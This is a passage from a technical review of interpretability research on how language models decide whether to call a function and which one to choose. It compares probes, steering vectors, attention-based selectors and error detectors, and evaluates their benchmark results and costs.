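A fair comparison with N-back would be to sharpen attention in Chen's failures, using heads that causally affect the function name. If that also had almost no effect, it would lend some support to the readout account. The N-back result can't replace this experiment, because matching identical letters at a known distance is much simpler than matching a request to one of several descriptions.

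### Needing a function and calling one

A model can also go wrong earlier, when it decides whether it needs a function at all. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models recognise that they need a function but fail to act on it.

They gave four models 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator available, and 817 factual questions from the TruthfulQA dataset with a search function. They counted a function as necessary if the model got the question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. The arithmetic results were:

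| Model | Needed but not called | Called but not needed | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 3.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.1% | 8.4% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% |

On the factual questions, the total mismatch was between 30.8% and 41.8%.

Not all of these mismatches are serious errors. Most of Qwen3 8B's are unnecessary calculator calls, which do little harm. The definition of need is also strict, because a single failure across repeated attempts is enough for a problem to count as needing a calculator. A model that answers a problem correctly 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts. When Cheng and colleagues increased the number of attempts from 5 to 15, the average share of arithmetic problems that needed a call rose from 26.2% to 34.7%.

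They then trained one linear probe to predict whether the model needed the function and another to predict whether the model would call it. Each probe has a direction in the hidden state along which its prediction changes most. The two directions were nearly orthogonal in the late layers at the last prompt token, just before the model answers. In Llama 3.1 70B, which they tested separately, the cosine similarity at the final layer was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for factual questions.

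Cheng and colleagues also treated the need probe's prediction as the model's recognition of need. For each question, they compared this prediction with whether a function was actually needed and what the model did. In most cases where the model's action didn't match the actual need, the probe was right. They conclude that the models often recognise the need for a function but don't call one.

### What a probe can prove about recognition

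A successful probe shows that a researcher can extract information from the hidden state, but not that the model treats the information as a belief or uses it at all. This matters here because Cheng and colleagues trained the probe on whether a function was actually needed, not on anything the model expressed.

The tracing method therefore tends to place errors between recognition and action. Suppose a model's action doesn't match its need on 40 of 100 questions, and a probe predicts the need with 90% accuracy on every kind of question. The probe will be right on 36 of the 40 mismatches, and in all 36 the model will appear to have recognized the need but failed to act on it. With a perfect probe, every mismatch would look like this, even if the model never used the information the probe reads.

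The nearly orthogonal probe directions may largely reflect the mismatch in behaviour rather than explain it. Cheng and colleagues' arithmetic counts give a correlation of only −0.07 to 0.22 between needing a calculator and calling it. Two accurate probes for such weakly correlated outcomes can't point in nearly the same direction.

The need probe may also rely on how difficult a problem looks. The arithmetic problems range from sums like 21 + 59 to chains of up to 39 numbers, so a probe could do well by decoding length alone. Cheng and colleagues note that need is easier to decode when the difficulty is visible in the problem's text, and their probe worked less well on factual questions. Training a classifier on only the text of each problem would show how much of the result depends on such clues.

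A causal test would help more. Cheng and colleagues changed the hidden state along the action probe's direction and corrected 66.2% to 100% of the mismatches they targeted. They didn't do the same with the need probe because no output independently shows what the model recognises, and they accept that their evidence for that probe is correlational. Changing the hidden state along the need probe's direction would still show whether the decision to call depends on that direction.

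They also asked the models whether they needed a function before letting them answer. On arithmetic, the yes-or-no replies correlated only weakly with actual need (0.07 to 0.23), but the models acted in line with their replies 80% to 98% of the time. By this measure, the models recognise need poorly but act consistently on their replies, the opposite of what the probe suggests. Asking also changed the decision to call on 18% to 49% of the arithmetic problems, so it isn't a neutral measurement.

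### One verb can decide whether the model calls

Researchers have better causal evidence about a model's decision to call a function than about its recognition that a call is needed. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Xijie Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) gave models coding tasks and a function for writing files. The models usually called the function when asked to "write" some code and answered in text when asked to "discuss" the same code. For each of seven models, the researchers kept 500 pairs of prompts in which changing the verb changed the decision.

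In Qwen3 8B, the tool-call vector is the average difference between the two hidden states at the last prompt token over 300 pairs. On the other 200 pairs, adding it to "discuss" requests made the model start a call every time, and subtracting it from "write" requests prevented every call. The same direction, rescaled for each setting, also switched every decision about searching the web, querying a database and sending email.

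The effects were smaller in more realistic conversations from tau2-bench, a successor to tau-bench. These prompts had 5,385 to 15,690 tokens and 16 to 43 functions. Subtracting the vector stopped 36.7% of Qwen3 8B's calls, and adding it produced a call on 70.0% of the turns where the model would have written text. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5% of decisions. Across all seven models, each with its own vector, subtracting it stopped 36.7% to 97.0% of calls, and adding it produced calls on 7.5% to 92.0% of such turns.

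Much of a model's tendency to call a function comes from the prompt's instructions on how to format a call. With the full prompt and a neutral verb such as "handle", Qwen3 8B started a call with an average probability of 0.85. With a verb like "discuss", the probability fell to 0.004. Without the format instructions, it was almost zero for both kinds of verb. Gong and colleagues traced part of the difference to features in the feed-forward blocks that suppress calls when the user asks for discussion. Turning off the writes of five of these features raised the call rate on such requests from zero to 25.5%.

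This shows how a request can suppress a default tendency to call, but it doesn't show a gap between what the model represents and what it does. It's reasonable to write a file when asked to "write" and to reply in text when asked to "discuss". To find a gap, Gong and colleagues would need to study cases where the model makes the wrong decision and check what its hidden state contained beforehand.

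### Functions that fit the details but not the request

One such error occurs when a function's parameters match a request but its purpose doesn't. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, describe a user who asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store. The only available function checks Nintendo Switch games. It has parameters for a game title and a region, so the model can fill in every field, but the result won't answer the question.

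Models sometimes call an unsuitable function when its parameters fit the request, a tendency the researchers call structural alignment bias. Their test has 5,050 prompts, each with one such function. Five models called it in 10.5% to 41.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.16% when the researchers paired requests and functions at random. Adding up to four more matching parameters raised the highest rate to 90.4%. Replacing one parameter with another that didn't fit reduced wrong calls by 58% in Qwen3 8B and 83% in Watt-Tool 8B, so the matching parameters helped cause the errors.

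Liu and colleagues multiplied attention weights by their gradients and identified one set of weights that supports checking the function's purpose and another that supports matching its parameters. In wrong calls, the purpose-checking set had less influence and the parameter-matching set had more.

Increasing the purpose-checking weights and reducing the others lowered Qwen3 8B's wrong calls from 30.4% to 4.3% on new kinds of function. An instruction to refuse unsuitable functions lowered them only to 19.9%. Every request in this test should end without a call, so any method that discourages calling would score well. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested requests that did need calls. Qwen3 8B's accuracy fell from 71% to 67% on single calls but rose from 62% to 66% on parallel ones.

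Here too, an internal change works better than a prompt repair, but that isn't clear evidence of a readout fault. A gradient depends on what the later layers do, so the purpose-checking weights could have less influence either because they retrieve too little information or because later layers use it less. The intervention changes attention, which could compensate for either problem.

Matching parameters could also make a model choose the wrong function from a list, especially if that function has a field for every detail in the request and the correct one doesn't. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, because their prompts contain only one function. Repeating the experiment with the correct function added to each prompt would show whether the bias also affects selection.

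### Deciding to call and choosing a function

The decision to call a function and the choice of which one happen at different points in the answer. A Qwen3 model first writes a special token that opens a call, then the function's name, so it can open a call correctly and still name the wrong function. The tool-call vector acts on the opening token, whereas Wu and colleagues' vectors for individual functions act just before the name. The coding prompts used to build Qwen3 8B's tool-call vector listed only one function, so they can't have given the vector any information about how the model distinguishes between listed functions.

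The answer format can combine the two decisions. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Yuqi Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to start each step with a heading such as "Reasoning", "Code" or "Search". Choosing "Search" therefore determines both that the model will use a function and what kind.

Chen and colleagues built a vector for each kind of function from the difference between its heading and "Reasoning". On math problems, adding the vector for code reduced Llama 3.1 8B's average number of calls from 1.93 to 0.35, while its accuracy fell only from 51.0% to 48.3%. The internal signatures of the different kinds of function overlapped little. The model could also have a general signal for opening a call, which would explain why Gong and colleagues' vector worked across functions.

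Chen's constrained scoring leaves out the decision to call a function, so a model's failure to act on a need for help can't explain those 198 errors. The tau2-bench experiment could have connected that decision to the choice of function, since adding the vector made Qwen3 8B start a call on 140 of 200 turns with many functions available. But Gong and colleagues measured only whether a call began, not whether the model then named a suitable function.

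## Can internal signals catch or correct a wrong call?

Internal signals can flag some wrong calls before the model makes them, but nobody has yet shown that acting on these signals reliably helps a model choose between functions when it writes its own calls. Chen's attention-based selector adds 12 points of accuracy on BFCL under constrained scoring, but the models are still slightly less accurate than when they write freely. In scripted multi-step conversations, it makes the choices much worse.

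### Which errors each signal detects

Researchers have built warning signals from attention weights, hidden states and single neurons. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the hidden states of a finished call. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the activity of individual feed-forward neurons. These results are hard to compare with those of Chen and of Wu and colleagues, because the signals detect different errors at different times.

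| Signal | When it is available | Errors it detects | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen's attention margin | Before the answer | Wrong function name | 0.787 |
| Chen's attention margin | After the answer | Wrong function name | 0.893 |
| Wu and colleagues' similarity gap | Before the answer | Wrong function name | 0.61–0.78 |
| Healy and colleagues' classifier | After the call | Wrong name or arguments | about 0.72 |
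| Ke and colleagues' neurons | Before the answer | Unnecessary or omitted call | 0.90–1.00 |
| Ke and colleagues' neurons | After the call | Wrong arguments | 0.86–0.90 |

Ke and colleagues studied three errors: calling a function when none fits, making no call when a suitable function is available, and calling a suitable function with wrong arguments. None of these categories covers choosing the wrong one of several suitable functions, so the near-perfect scores in the table don't concern that choice. For the first two errors, they ran each prompt eight times and kept only the prompts the model got right every time or wrong every time. This removed the borderline prompts, which are probably the hardest to classify.

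Healy and colleagues count a call as wrong if either the function name or the arguments differ from the reference, and they report only a combined result. Their test consists mostly of calculations, such as loan payments and body mass index. The classifier judged 74% of Qwen 7B's calls accurately, but 83% of those calls were correct, so labeling every call correct would have been more accurate. The classifier did better than this baseline on GPT-OSS-20B (86% against 76%) and Llama 3.1 8B (73% against 57%).

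Running the model three times and checking whether the calls agreed was more accurate still, at 94% to 95%. This check caught more of the wrong calls than Healy and colleagues' classifier did for GPT-OSS-20B (79% against 53%) and Llama (73% against 61%), but fewer for Qwen (45% against 62%). Healy and colleagues say that their classifier catches more of the errors, but they seem to compare its average over right and wrong calls with the check's figure for wrong calls alone.

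A developer can't use Chen's attention margin to detect wrong calls, because calculating it requires knowing which function is correct. A detector could instead use the gap between the two definitions that get the most attention, but Chen doesn't report an AUROC for that. The AUROCs of 0.893 and 0.787 therefore describe how attention differs between successes and failures, and a developer couldn't obtain them in practice.

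Chen also compared the margin with a probe trained on the final layer's hidden state to predict whether the choice would be wrong:

| Test and model | Attention margin, after the answer | Probe, before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.922 | 0.97 |
| Synthetic, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.573 | 0.98 |
| BFCL, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.898 | 0.736 |
| BFCL, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.824 | 0.857 |

The probe did better than the margin in three of the four cases, even though the margin uses the correct answer and the tokens the model has already written. The probe's scores on the synthetic tests may be too high, because those tests draw on only 24 functions and repeat each task in several versions. A probe could do well there by learning which functions the model tends to confuse, which would help less on the varied functions in BFCL.

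### The similarity gap and the model's own probabilities

Wu and colleagues' signal can be computed without knowing the correct answer. They compare the request's hidden state with each function's tool vector and subtract the second-highest similarity from the highest. Similarities of 0.92 and 0.86, for example, give a gap of 0.06. Wrong calls tend to have smaller gaps.

They compared this with three signals from the model's output probabilities: the margin between the first tokens of the two leading names, the probability of the name the model wrote, and the margin between the summed log probabilities of the two leading full names. The table gives the AUROC for each signal on BFCL.

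| Model | Wrong calls | Similarity gap | First-token margin | Written name | Full-name margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20 of 495 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13 of 496 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 61 of 455 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 469 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

The similarity gap did clearly better than the first-token margin on every model except Qwen. But the full-name margin did about as well as the gap, so it isn't clear that the hidden state adds anything to the output probabilities. The estimates are also imprecise. With only 13 errors, the 95% interval for Gemma 3 12B runs from 0.64 to 0.90. Wu and colleagues therefore rank the calls without proposing a threshold for an alarm.

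They did calculate the effect of withholding the calls with the smallest gaps. Withholding 30% of Gemma 3 4B's calls would have caught 75% of its errors, but it would have stopped about 134 correct calls to catch 15 wrong ones. The same policy would have caught only 43% of Qwen 3 4B's errors, reducing the error rate from 13.4% across all its calls to 11.0% among those remaining.

### Hard requests and unlucky runs

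A signal can have a high AUROC just because it separates hard requests from easy ones. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 easy requests right and 50 of 100 hard ones. A signal that did nothing else would have an AUROC of 0.78, as high as that of the best similarity gap. Within either group, it would be no better than chance at telling right calls from wrong ones.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) compares successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of coding agents, also recommends reporting the AUROC within each task. It argues that the cause of a failure determines whether stopping, switching to another model or trying again can help.

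The hidden state at the last prompt token is the same every time a model receives the same prompt. A signal read there can therefore identify requests that risk a wrong function choice, but it can't distinguish correct from incorrect runs of the same prompt. That may be enough to decide when to ask the user to confirm a call, but it doesn't show whether a second attempt would be better.

### Why a good prediction may not prevent a failure

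Even an accurate warning can do harm if responding to it disrupts runs that were going well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to watch AI agents and predict whether they would fail. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the conversation. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks the small model hadn't seen.

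On HotPotQA, a test whose questions require several facts, these interventions never raised the average success rate. GLM-4.7 was unaffected at best, and Qwen3 8B lost at least 2.3 points. MiniMax-M2.1's rate fell from 64.0% to 38.5% even with the least harmful version.

Vasudev and colleagues explain this with a simple formula. If an agent fails a share *p* of its tasks without help, and the intervention rescues a share *r* of those failures but spoils a share *d* of the successes, then

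change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The intervention helps only when *p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*), where *p* is the agent's failure rate, *r* is the share of failures the intervention rescues, and *d* is the share of successes it spoils. In a pilot on ALFWorld, a test of simulated household tasks, Qwen3 8B failed 89% of the time. The intervention rescued about 12% of the failures and spoiled about 56% of the successes, so it needed a failure rate above 82% to help. In the full test, the success rate rose by 2.8 points with added warnings. If the same rescue and spoiling rates applied to an agent that failed only 40% of its tasks, the intervention would lower the success rate by about 29 points.

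Better prediction would have helped only a little. On HotPotQA, intervening only in runs that were going to fail would have gained just 4.0 to 7.7 points, because the agents often couldn't recover after a correct warning. Most of the damage evidently came from interrupting the agent at all rather than from poor timing, since Qwen3 8B succeeded in 49.0% of runs with random interventions at the same rate, 51.0% with the trained predictor and 57.0% with no interventions.

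Some interventions do pass this test. Ke and colleagues changed the model's internal state only when their classifiers predicted an unnecessary or omitted call. Across six models, unnecessary calls fell from 13.1% to 2.6%, and correct calls on requests that needed a function rose from 68.9% to 83.1%. The predictions mattered, because when the researchers shuffled which of Qwen3 4B's prompts triggered the change, the rate of unnecessary calls was 24.3%, compared with 3.4% under the real predictions. The correction also happened around the decision to call, before the model had started any work that the change could disrupt. But the method affects whether the model makes a call, so these results don't show that a similar method would correct which function it chooses.

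### Chen's selector

Chen proposes a correction for that choice which doesn't need to know the answer. It works as follows:

1. Score every listed name under constrained scoring and keep the three most probable.
2. Measure how much attention each of those three definitions gets at the last prompt token.
3. Compare the scores of the two most probable names. If the difference is at least as large as the model's median difference over all requests, keep the most probable name.
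4. If the difference is smaller, choose the definition with the most attention.

Suppose the Lisbon prompt also lists get_air_quality. The average log probabilities are −0.31 for get_weather_forecast, −0.35 for get_current_weather and −1.20 for get_air_quality. The top two differ by 0.04. If the model's median difference is 0.50, the selector treats the model as uncertain and uses attention shares instead. These are 0.05, 0.09 and 0.03, in the same order, so the selector switches the choice to get_current_weather.

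Because the threshold is the median, the selector can change at most about half of the choices. In synthetic tests with near-synonymous functions, always choosing the most-attended of the three names raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 19.9 points but lowered Qwen2.5 3B's by 4.7. With the threshold, both models improved, by 12.6 and 11.0 points respectively. Chen also tried boosting attention to each of the three definitions in turn and choosing the function whose probability rose highest. This lowered accuracy by 32 points, since the boost could also make a wrong function look certain.

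On BFCL, the selector corrected 128 of the 198 constrained failures and turned 21 of the 702 successes into failures. The gain was about the same when Chen set the threshold on half the tasks and tested it on the rest. The table's last column shows how often the same models named the correct function when they wrote the call themselves.

| Test and model | Constrained scoring | With the selector | Free generation |
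|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 81.3% | 88.0% | 89.3% |
| BFCL, Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 90.0% | 94.3% |
| BFCL, Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 91.7% | 94.0% |
| BFCL, all three | 78.0% | 89.9% | 92.6% |
| Seal-Tools, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 79.6% | 91.5% | 89.1% |
| Seal-Tools, Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4% | 87.4% | 92.9% |
| Seal-Tools, Llama 3.1 8B | 76.5% | 93.2% | 94.2% |
| Seal-Tools, all three | 75.9% | 90.7% | 92.1% |

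The selector scores 11.9 points higher than constrained scoring on BFCL and 14.9 points higher on Seal-Tools, but it scores 2.7 and 1.4 points lower than free generation. It beats free generation in only one case in the table, Qwen2.5 1.5B on Seal-Tools. On BFCL, the selector removes a net 107 failures, while free generation removes a net 131. The selector's gain may therefore come largely from undoing errors that constrained scoring introduced.

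Attention still contains useful information about the choice, since the selector corrects six times as many names as it breaks. A similar selector that compared hidden states, without using any example requests, gained only 5.1 points and broke about four times as many names. But to be useful, the attention selector would have to correct names that models get wrong when they generate freely, where there is less room for improvement. At the free-generation failure rate of 7.4%, Vasudev and colleagues' formula gives a gain of about 2 points if the selector matches Chen's rates of 65% of wrong names corrected and 3% of right names broken. Even this assumes that the remaining failures are as easy to correct as the constrained ones.

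### From the right name to a correct call

Chen turned the selector's choice into a whole call by putting the chosen function's name at the start of the answer and letting the model write the arguments. The table shows the share of fully correct calls across the three models.

| How the model produces the call | BFCL | Seal-Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the whole call freely | 57.2% | 57.9% |
| Continues from the constrained choice | 32.9% | 34.8% |
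| Continues from the selector's choice | 38.1% | 43.5% |
| Continues from the correct name | 40.9% | 48.0% |

The selector improves on the constrained choice, but on BFCL it falls 19.1 points short of free generation. Always forcing the most-attended of the three names, without checking for uncertainty, falls 18.3 points short. A better selector couldn't close the gap, because forcing even the correct name leaves the models 16.3 points behind free generation.

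Chen put the recommendation into the prompt as a one-line hint and let the model write the whole call, rather than forcing the name. Fully correct calls on BFCL rose from 57.2% to 59.0%, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.06). Most of the gain came from Qwen2.5 1.5B, which improved by 6.0 points, while Llama gained 0.7 and Qwen2.5 7B lost 1.3. The hint may help a weak model, but Chen doesn't claim it as a general improvement.

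The attention bias provides clearer evidence about real errors, because Chen also applied it while the models generated text freely. It still requires knowing the correct function, so it can't be deployed.

| Attention bias | Correct name | Wrong names corrected | Right names broken | Fully correct call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9% | – | – | 63.0% |
| 1 | 95% | 56% | 2% | 61% |
| 2 | 94% | 67% | 4% | 59% |
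| 4 | 61% | 48% | 38% | 25% |
| 8 | 20% | 25% | 80% | 7% |

(The starting figure of 63.0% differs from the 57.2% above, probably because Chen used a simpler check of the arguments in this run.)

A bias of 1 is small and would raise a definition's share of one head's attention from 5% to about 12.5%, yet it corrected about 36 of the 64 wrong names. This result is much better evidence about the models' real mistakes than the result from a bias of 8 under constrained scoring. But the models may simply have given the right definition too little attention, or the right and wrong names may have had nearly equal scores, and either explanation fits the result as well as Chen's threshold explanation does.

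The corrected names didn't produce more correct calls. A bias of 2 fixed 13% of the calls that had failed and broke 13% of those that had been fully correct. Chen describes this effect as "net-zero", but the share of fully correct calls fell by about 4 points because there were more successes than failures. Argument values come mostly from the user's request, and extra attention to the function definition leaves less for the request.

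### Conversations with several steps

Corrections become riskier when a task needs several calls. On BFCL, the selector changed about 3% of correct choices to wrong ones. If it did so at the same rate at each step of a ten-step task, it would introduce at least one error in about 26% of the runs that would otherwise have been correct.

In Chen's scripted tau-bench conversations, the selector lowered accuracy by 27 points. Attention before the answer was a poor guide, with the margin's AUROC at 0.48 in one of the two smallest models and 0.73 in the other. After the answer, the AUROC rose to 0.985 and 0.998, but Chen doesn't rely on these figures because only seven different functions were correct across the four steps. The selector couldn't have used the later signal anyway, since it has to act before the answer.

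Wu and colleagues tested a different correction on 20 airline tasks from tau-bench. At each call, they decoded a function from the model's hidden state. If it differed from the model's choice, they used the decoded function instead, unless the arguments were incompatible. Across five models, the change ranged from six fewer tasks solved to one more (−30 to +5 percentage points), and none of the differences was statistically significant. Decoding from the best of four layers gave Gemma 3 4B a gain of 10 points, but they picked that layer using the same tasks.

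This result is unsurprising because instruction-tuned models wrote the correct function on BFCL more often than the decoder identified it, so the model is often right when the two disagree. Wu and colleagues also suggest that replacing a call may disrupt the model's plan, or that the longer conversation may make the hidden state harder to decode.

### Computing cost and access

The selector adds fairly little time on short prompts. Chen measured about 15 milliseconds for the pass that collects attention, plus the time to score three names, while writing a call took 226 to 283 milliseconds. Chen puts the total time at about 1.2 times that of ordinary generation. This estimate seems to leave out the scoring needed to find the three most probable names, which would take longer with a longer list.

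Memory could be a bigger problem on long prompts. Software that returns every attention weight has to store one for each pair of tokens, in every head of every layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, a 15,000-token prompt would produce about 230 billion weights, or 460 gigabytes at two bytes each. The selector needs only the weights from the last prompt token, about 15 million, so a purpose-built program could avoid most of this memory use. However, vLLM doesn't expose even those weights.

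Computing the similarity gap takes less than a tenth of a millisecond once the model has read the prompt, and each stored tool vector uses 10 to 16 kibibytes. The method requires access to hidden states and a few example requests for every function. Computing the full-name margin, which predicted errors about as well, took 138 to 446 milliseconds with four functions to choose from, more than twice as long as reading the prompt.

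Developers who use closed models cannot access any of the internal signals. They can instead run the model several times and compare the calls, which requires only the output. This multiplies the cost of each call and misses any error that the model repeats every time.
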